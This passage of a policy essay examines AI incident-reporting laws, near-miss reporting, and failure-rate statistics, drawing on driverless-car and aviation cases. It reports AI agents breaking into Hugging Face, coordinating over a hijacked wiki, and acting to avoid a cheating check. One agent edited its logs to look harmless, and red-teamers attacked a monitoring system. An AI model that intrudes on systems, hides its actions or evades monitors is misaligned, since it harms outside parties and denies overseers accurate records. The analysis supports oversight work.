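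Once New York's law takes effect, it will apply only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, was a public product, but an internal research model might never run in the state, so the law might not cover it.

The EU's rules have almost the opposite gap. The Next Web points out that their reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, and the model that carried out most of the breach was never put on the market. The American laws define a covered model by the computing power used to train it, so they can apply to one that nobody outside the company has used. The EU's rules might still cover the breach because of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it, but it is doubtful that the theft of some code and credentials meets their definition, which is based on outcomes such as serious harm to health or property,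 or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Almost no official record

The few known filings don't match the events that have attracted the most attention. OpenAI has sent the European Commission a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but would not say when the report arrived. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, so the report's date matters for judging whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The spokesperson did not confirm a report on the Hugging Face breach.

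The United States has no official figures yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, and the entry for it in the state's register of such reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. New York's first summary is due a year later and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public records laws.

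If California's summary lists no incidents, it will be hard to interpret. Perhaps nothing serious enough happened, developers adopted the state's narrow reading, or a developer broke the law by not reporting an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The summary would also include no figure for exposure, so nobody could use the 3/n rule to work out which failure rates are consistent with zero incidents.

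*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, which suggests that such events are fairly common. The release does not list them, so readers cannot tell whether the figure counts incidents, runs or agents. If it is even roughly right, a summary based on the current threshold could leave out nearly all of these incidents.

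### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

One problem with broad reporting rules is noise. Anthropic's first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and the review of them confirmed four serious incidents. A law that required a report whenever a test showed signs of internet access would overwhelm any agency, and even a more sensible rule could overwhelm a small staff. Suppose officials have time to study 50 reports a year. Under a narrow trigger they receive 50, five of which contain an important warning, and they find all five. Under a broad trigger they receive 5,000, of which 50 contain an important warning. If they choose 50 reports to study at random, they will find on average one such warning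 every two years, a tenth as many as under the narrow trigger, even though they receive ten times as many.

Reporting also burdens companies. The people who can explain an incident are often the ones trying to stop it, and a detailed report due within days could distract them. Reports may also contain trade secrets, or details of unfixed security flaws that would help attackers if leaked.

Companies may also look less carefully if what they find creates legal trouble. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a reporting duty that applies only to what a company learns in a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. The same could happen with transcript searches, since a developer that never searches would have nothing to disclose. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident after it had continued searching. According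 to act legal, the European Commission has tried to reduce the fear of legal trouble by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The case for including near misses and internal use

Arnold and Llerena object that a law that requires reports only after death or injury will mostly produce reports of events the public would hear about anyway. They add that the fourth category requires a developer to know what an incident means before it has to report it. Officials need the report partly to find out whether the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena recommend including model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, as well as events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safety or security.

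Earlier reporting of OpenAI's alerts might have given warning before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the activity that responders investigated on 27 June had been reportable within 72 hours, a report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. For the takeover of the internal service on 5 July, the deadlines would have been 8 July and 20 July. A near-miss rule with California's deadline would therefore not have required a report in time to help in either case.

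Even a prompt report might not have prevented the breach, because an official would have had to read it, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests within days. Reporting would more likely have helped by requiring somebody at OpenAI to write down what the agents had done and decide who should sign the account. The leaders who handled the 5 July response might have learned of the message board if OpenAI had prepared a report on the June alert.

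Some of the most revealing failures happen before a model is released, as this one did. Developers use their newest models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. California's law already covers internal use. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But the summaries won't include risks that the assessments missed. The incident reports require little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that.

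Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to get more information without overwhelming anyone. A developer could send a brief notice of a serious event at once and a full account after dealing with it. It could report less urgent events periodically, with names removed and similar cases grouped together. They also want agencies to have the power to ask follow-up questions and adjust the rules, since some kinds of event will become less informative once people understand them. Aviation goes further, with confidential schemes for voluntarily reporting near misses.

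Periodic reports would suit near misses well. Officials don't need a separate document about every blocked attempt to leave a test environment, but they would learn a lot from a quarterly total, especially if developers also had to report the number of runs in which an attempt was possible. If there were 50 attempts in 1,000 such runs one quarter and 60 in 10,000 the next, the total alone would look slightly worse, even though attempts had become much rarer.

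OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and the governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order emergency shutdowns. The effect of these proposals will depend on how the reporting trigger is worded. If legislators only lower the amount of damage required, the law will still miss events like the June alert, in which nobody had yet found any harm.

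Under a broader duty to report, the companies that search most carefully could also appear to have the worst records, which would make companies harder to compare. If one developer reviews every transcript and another reviews 5%, and both have 40 similar near misses that each affect a single run, the first may report nearly all of them and the second about two. Regulators could avoid rewarding the second company by requiring each developer to state what share of its transcripts it searched, how it searched them, and how many planted incidents the search caught.

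## Driverless cars: judging safety from one crash or millions of miles

AI developers rarely publish how much their systems are used, which is needed to turn incident counts into failure rates. Driverless cars are the main exception. Their operators must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, police record human drivers' crashes on the same streets, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Yet California was reacting to particular events, not a failure rate, when it took driverless cars off some or all of its roads in 2023 and again in 2026.

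### What the Cruise crash showed about the car

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a collision. She survived with severe injuries.

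Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian and then mistook the collision for a side impact. But Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her. Its software did not recognise that another car was about to hit her in the next lane, then lost track of her, and then started to pull over as if it had not just run over a person. Her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras.

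A single crash is a poor guide to how often Cruise's taxis would hit people. This one was much better evidence of what the taxis would do after hitting someone, because every car with the same software would probably have made the same mistake in the same situation. Engineers can check that in a simulator without waiting for another crash. Koopman adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a more cautious rule, such as requiring a car that has hit a pedestrian to wait for a remote worker's approval before moving again.

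### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise did not volunteer that its car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems sometimes stopped them from playing it, according to Fortune (2024). Even when the full video played, nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, and two people familiar with the video said that part was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

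It is less clear who at Cruise knew what. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman concludes that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Fortune later reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the contractors saw. A breakdown in communication might explain why Cruise didn't mention the dragging on the first night, but it cannot explain why staff didn't mention it in the meetings where they played the video.

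The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. According to Luu's notes on the report, the investigators interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators, and left it to others to assess the safety of the cars. The report is therefore useful evidence of what people at Cruise said to one another, but weaker evidence of their motives.

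### Which failing justified the suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits in late October 2023, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its service, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

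The fault in the car was enough to justify an immediate halt, because it could kill someone, it was probably in every vehicle, and Cruise could reduce the danger by changing what its cars did after a collision. But once Cruise had fixed and tested the software, this fault would have given regulators little reason to keep the cars off the road.

The poor disclosure is a better argument for a long suspension, because regulators rely on a company's own reports for much of what they know about its cars. If a company reports two serious failures, regulators who trust it can treat two as the total, but those who suspect it leaves out half would guess four. A software update can't remove that doubt, which extends to everything the company reported before the crash. The finding of no intentional deception helps only a little, since regulators lack the same facts whether a company hides them or fails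 to mention them.

People who treat these two failings as one can easily learn the wrong lesson. A rival that watched Cruise collapse might become more open with officials but never check whether its own cars would drive off with somebody underneath. GM's withdrawal also meant that nobody would find out how safe a repaired fleet was, as usually happens when people avoid an option after a bad result.

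### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to prove itself by driving alone. In 2013, American road crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a fleet must cover n miles without a death, where n comes from the 3/n rule in reverse:

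n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what a fleet would need to support stronger claims.

| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Miles needed, judged by deaths | Miles needed, judged by reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| It is no worse than human drivers, assuming it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
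| What its own failure rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| It is better than human drivers, if it is really 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Safe fleets will often fail the 275-million-mile test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 578 million. A death in the first 275 million miles would therefore be weak evidence that driverless cars are more deadly than human drivers.

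### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly RAND's figure, but it does not show that Waymo has passed RAND's test. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It counts them with other crashes that cause "serious injury or worse".

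The evidence on injuries is far stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, instead of the 1,023 expected of human drivers, and about three crashes causing serious injury or death, instead of 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. With 182 injury crashes, the margin of error from chance is only about 15% of Waymo's rate, so any serious mistake would have to come from how Waymo made the comparison.

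The total pools many versions of the software, which may be a problem. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the cars and software make firm conclusions difficult. If a new version doubled the injury rate and drove 10 million miles, it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of seven, but the 82% reduction would shrink by only about half a percentage point.

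Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that smaller groups of miles give less reliable comparisons. A separate count for the new version would still give much better warning of a problem. If the injury rate had not changed, 13 or more crashes in 10 million miles would occur only about one time in 50. Waymo is right about serious injuries, because at its past rate, about 0.1 such crashes would be expected over that distance, which is too few for anyone to detect a doubling.

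The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles where Waymo drives in San Francisco, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show 66% fewer injury crashes, instead of the 90% found against San Francisco drivers. Waymo therefore weights the human figures by where its cars drive within each county. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and neither the Waymo nor the human figures include much driving in snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

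A safety comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones. That is sensible for estimating what happens when its taxis replace ordinary traffic, but someone choosing between a Waymo and a lift from a sober friend needs a different comparison. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Waymo has no matching crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

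The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. By their formula, a fleet could have shown it was as safe as that year's drivers by driving 173 million miles without a death, about 100 million fewer than it would need for the drivers of 2013.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. But the reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag goes off, where Waymo makes no such adjustment, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain the result.

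### What independent researchers found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

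The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a flattering method. The results for all crashes varied more by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the study had few miles of data. The IIHS study also depends on mileage figures that Waymo supplied.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily shares its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes of the kind drivers would normally report, but could not calculate a crash rate. Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI field, yet most of it comes from one company with a good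 record to show.

### A good average and a closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too, but its taxis kept running on ordinary streets.

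*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying there were no injuries or collisions. These were near misses, so the number of injuries is less useful than knowing what would have happened if a worker had been in the way. The cars might well have braked. On city streets, they have had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. But that figure comes entirely from slower roads, and a car needs more room to stop at freeway speeds.

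Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have not driven enough miles on them. The 82% figure and the DMV's decision therefore concern different kinds of driving. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that nobody should assume a system built for one setting will work in another. Her example was Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses.

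The two findings could both be true even if the average did include freeways, because an average, like a model's overall audit score, can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous there as an average human driver, their overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Passengers would still be much safer on average, but road workers, who don't benefit from the safer rides, would be in far more danger.

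Three cars in one closure may also represent one software mistake made three times, and there is no public figure for how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Three failures would be alarming if the cars had met ten closures, but might be better than human drivers manage if they had met 10,000. The DMV had a stronger reason to act than the count alone, because the November incidents showed that Waymo's earlier fix had not worked reliably. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo paused its freeway service then and began to bring it back in late July.

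The response also fitted the evidence better than a ban on all driving would have. It covered the roads where the failure had recurred and let the city service, which has a long and good record, continue. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can test this directly, whereas driving another 100 million miles on city streets would not help. The restriction may still reduce safety if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers on freeways, but nobody can say by how much without comparing the two there.

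### What could replace miles for general-purpose AI

The mile is an unusually convenient unit for measuring the safety of driverless cars. Risk builds up as a car drives, distance roughly measures how much service passengers get, and human drivers can be measured in the same unit. No unit for a general-purpose AI model has all three advantages.

| Unit of exposure | Failures it suits | Main weakness |
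|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Flattery, dangerous advice | One may last two minutes and another for months |
| Task | Mistakes by coding or office agents | Tasks get longer as models improve |
| Action with outside effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file | Unauthorised or destructive acts | Most such actions carry almost no risk |
| Task with no permitted way to finish | Intrusions like those in Anthropic's tests | Developers rarely know how many arise |

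Counting failures per action instead of per task can reverse a safety ranking. An older agent might fail once in 1,000 tasks of ten actions each, and a newer one once in 500 tasks of 100 actions each. The newer agent fails twice as often per task but only a fifth as often per action. For unauthorised behaviour, the best rate to use in general is probably failures per action with outside effects, with a separate rate for tasks that have no permitted solution. Customers deciding whether to hand over a whole job also need the rate per task.

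A human benchmark would be harder to find for AI models that do office work. Police forces have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often office workers delete the wrong database or use a password they shouldn't. Developers can compare a new model with an old one, but that doesn't show whether either is safer than the person it replaces.

A popular AI model builds up exposure quickly. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users could pass 275 million conversations within days, while Waymo took years to approach that many miles. But AI failures are harder to count than crashes. A serious crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while an AI agent's intrusion may be recorded only in a transcript that nobody reads.

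Even a perfect count of failures would not be enough, because failures differ so much in severity. A model that makes one $1 million mistake per million tasks fails 99% less often than a model that makes 100 mistakes costing $100 each, but it does 100 times as much damage. It would also have about a 90% chance of completing a 100,000-task test without a failure. Waymo publishes separate rates for all injuries and for serious ones, and AI developers could likewise report minor failures, such as a misdirected email, separately from serious ones, such as a break-in at another company.

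Failures of general-purpose AI can also be far more closely linked than car crashes. A faulty update could affect a whole fleet of taxis, but each taxi would still have to encounter a dangerous situation before it crashed. Millions of copies of a model can receive the same malicious instruction within an hour, and agents can pass an attack method to one another, as they did before the Hugging Face breach.

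RAND's formula can be badly wrong when failures come in bursts. A system with a 10% chance each year of a shared fault that causes 10,000 failures at once would average 1,000 failures a year, but it would have a 59% chance of no failures in its first five years. After five years without a failure, it might have completed billions of tasks, and the formula would give it an excellent score. For such a fault, the relevant sample is closer to five years than to billions of tasks.

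## Remedies: near-miss reports, independent investigators and better sampling

Developers of general-purpose AI cannot wait for enough failures to calculate reliable rates, so they have to learn more from the few they know about. Aviation, medicine and statistics offer several ways to do this. Most assume that organisations improve after examining a rare failure, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

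### Whether organisations learn from rare failures

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. For each launch, they counted the organisation's earlier successes and failures and tested how well each count predicted failure. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. What organisations learned from failure also lasted for years, while what they learned from success often faded quickly, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

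Desai illustrates the difference with two space shuttle flights. On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission went well. NASA counted the near miss as a success, so it did little to follow it up and learned little from it. Insulation also broke off when Columbia took off in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that an investigative commission then went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews.

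*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual statistical method in this research, which it lists Madsen and Desai as using, can produce evidence of learning where there is none. In one test, a computer simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before, and six failed. From these data, the method produced a statistically significant estimate that each past failure had cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 1%.

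The error comes from the way the counts build up. Suppose we group the attempts by how many failures came before them. Every group, except possibly the last, is then a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the count of past successes is at its highest for that group, so the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely. To keep the overall failure rate level, it must also estimate that past failures make later attempts safer.

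The same paper proposes testing for learning by looking at the next few attempts after a failure. In data on liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning, and by some measures one failed operation made another slightly more likely. The paper did not rerun the rocket study, so this result does not refute it. A test that covers only the next few operations would also miss slower learning, and rocket builders often spend months redesigning a part before they launch again. Still, the transplant result is a good reason not to assume that a developer has learned from an incident just because it had one.

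An organisation must also recognise a failure before it can learn from it. If a patient becomes ill while using a medical pump, the pump may be faulty, a nurse may have set it wrongly, or the illness may be unrelated. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, a 2018 study of medical-device reports by Maslach, Branzei and colleagues, examines this problem. As its title suggests, a company that discards every ambiguous report as noise may lose useful information. AI developers face the same choice about whether to discard alerts like OpenAI's of 27 June.

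### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

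A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details on a detachable strip. At least two analysts, usually retired pilots or controllers, read it. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, and they may phone the reporter to ask for more detail. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. They add the edited account to a public database, where researchers and airlines can search for similar cases.

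The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, and if it learns of the violation in some other way, it will usually waive the fine or suspension. To qualify, the person must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

This protection encourages people to report, but it also affects what they report. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times and report half of these cases to avoid a penalty. They also meet a confusing runway sign 5,000 times but report only 4% of those cases, because nobody would punish them for it. The database will hold 500 reports about altitude and 200 about the sign, though the sign problem was five times as common. The reports show that each problem occurred at least that many times, but not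 how often it actually occurred or on how many flights it could have occurred.

### Copying the system for AI

Arnold and Llerena's proposal for periodic, anonymized reports of AI near misses uses part of this design. A fuller version would let individual engineers report to a neutral body that could not fine or sue their employer. The body would warn other developers about urgent hazards and publish the rest with names removed.

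The July incidents suggest that such warnings could lead other organisations to stop their own tests, but only if those organisations see that the warning applies to them. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. However, AISI ran its own tests with open internet access from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after the announcement, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026).

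Anonymity would be much harder than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. Anyone in the field would recognize OpenAI from a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. The neutral body could wait until it had several similar cases and publish them together, though other developers might repeat the mistake in the meantime.

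Old reports can remain useful even though AI systems change quickly. Many facts about a particular model go out of date, but the mistakes that recurred across companies in 2026 mostly concerned the tests, such as unintended internet access, exercises with no solution and vague limits on what a model could do. The rules Anthropic drew up for its outside testers after the July incidents would make as much sense for other companies' models.

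Trade secrets are a more serious problem, although companies have already shared sensitive transcripts with outsiders. Every extra recipient adds some risk. METR, which reviews confidential material from several developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Liability may be the hardest objection to answer. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and a company's lawyers will worry that a candid report could be used against it in court. Aviation's protection is of limited use as a model because it shields people from losing their licences, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers would need protection from their employers, who would themselves want protection from lawsuits. Broad immunity for companies could leave victims with no remedy,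 so legislators would probably have to limit it to events that harmed nobody.

### Accident boards and invited investigators

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious aviation crashes. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts and help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. It can demand evidence, but it cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

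No AI investigator has comparable powers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. Anthropic has since engaged METR, on quite different terms, to investigate its own four incidents.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with extensions by mutual agreement |
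| Questions | The board decides | Seven agreed questions | The four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened |
| Access to people | Can compel testimony | Spoke in depth with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Control of publication | The board | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not mentioned in Anthropic's outline of the agreement |

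The review at OpenAI is the only one of the two with published results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

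Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the scope, but a crash investigation can take over a year, and the findings of this investigation came out within seven weeks of the attack.

The evidence improved a great deal during those weeks. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which the investigators had already seen. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially each time. If they had published after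 the first visit, their independent report would have relied on a sample that OpenAI had selected by outcome.

The wider data also allow a more useful estimate, which is that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, joined the attack. An agent that found the board was therefore quite likely to take part, though the agents influenced one another and the figure might be very different in another incident.

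The investigation still had limits when it ended. The investigators could not question the internal model responsible for most of the activity, or use it to run replays like Anthropic's, because OpenAI had shut it down and cut off access even for its own researchers. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach, to analyse most of it. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they expect that other errors remain.

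They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions without a note in the text. It did limit them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, and they paraphrased others. An accident board doesn't need the manufacturer's goodwill to investigate the next crash, so it doesn't face this pressure.

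### Whether investigations changed anyone's mind

Between July and late August, OpenAI's explanation shifted from a security failure towards misaligned models. METR was working at OpenAI for part of that time, and OpenAI based its technical report partly on METR's work, so METR probably had some influence on the shift. But OpenAI was also running its own investigation, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two.

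The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Trying to avoid detection led them to do something much worse than the original cheating. A developer that threatens stricter checks without also removing the impossible tasks might therefore encourage more elaborate deception.

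Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 9 September. METR's list of publications contained no report on the incidents as of 23 November, so its investigation cannot yet have had much public effect. But preparing for it helped, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic first attributed the incidents to an operational failure and later to reckless models. This was the largest change in its conclusions, and it came from its own researchers.

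AISI investigated its July incident itself. In August, it warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions and could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", so one leading explanation was that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation in the study AISI published in October. The model kept attacking even when given strong evidence that the software maintainer was real.

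AISI (2026) now says that failures of alignment contributed to the incident, which goes further than its August statement. According to *Deviant Machines*, AISI had already found that faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

AISI is independent of Anthropic, which built Mythos 5, but not of the people who gave the model open internet access. It therefore had more reason to excuse the test than the model. Anthropic, which had the opposite interest, has also analyzed the incident. Investigators with opposing interests are a useful check on each other, especially where they agree.

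A second source of incidents can also reveal behaviour that is missing from the first. Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four incidents it assessed, but those incidents involved only seven runs. Even if the runs were independent, seven without concealment would be compatible with a concealment rate as high as 35%. In AISI's worst case, when somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

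Outside investigators can test safeguards before an incident happens. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise was a more independent check on the monitors than OpenAI's own calculation about the Hugging Face attack.

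### Looking where nobody has raised an alarm

Investigators can do only so much with the failures that reach them. Four practices would improve the evidence itself.

| Practice | Bias it addresses | Main cost | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of unflagged transcripts | Undersampling of failure | Computing and reviewers' time | METR used random samples at OpenAI; no developer is known to publish routine audits |
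| Publishing exposure with counts | Overreaction to a single failure or a clean record | Revealing commercial information | AISI for its July incident, Waymo for its mileage |
| Recording predictions before an investigation | Hindsight and superstitious learning | A few hours, and some embarrassment | No known routine use by developers |
| Small, safe trials of rejected options | The hot-stove effect | Training runs and staff time | Anthropic, after its incidents |

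A developer that studies only the transcripts its monitor flags learns nothing about what the monitor misses. Suppose a company stores a million transcripts and its monitor flags 20,000, of which 400 turn out to be near misses. Reviewers then read a random sample of 1,000 from the other 980,000 and find two more. Each transcript in the sample represents 980 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 1,960 near misses and caught about 17% of the total.

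That estimate rests on only two cases, so its range is wide. The monitor may have missed anywhere from about 240 to 7,100 near misses, which means it caught between 5% and 63% of them. The company still knows far more than it did before, when it could have believed that the monitor caught everything. Reading 10,000 transcripts would narrow the range considerably.

Random audits are a poor way to find the rarest and worst incidents. Six runs in the first 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched involved an intrusion. Reviewers would have had to read a random sample of about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They would do better to read a larger share of the riskiest runs, such as those where a model could not finish its task, and a smaller share of the rest. As long as they record how likely they were to pick each transcript, they can still estimate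 the total number of incidents.

METR used $400,000 of computing to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each, so analyzing 1,000 at the same depth would cost roughly $300,000. Most audits should cost far less, because METR's transcripts were extremely long and its investigators also had to reconstruct how hundreds of agents had worked together.

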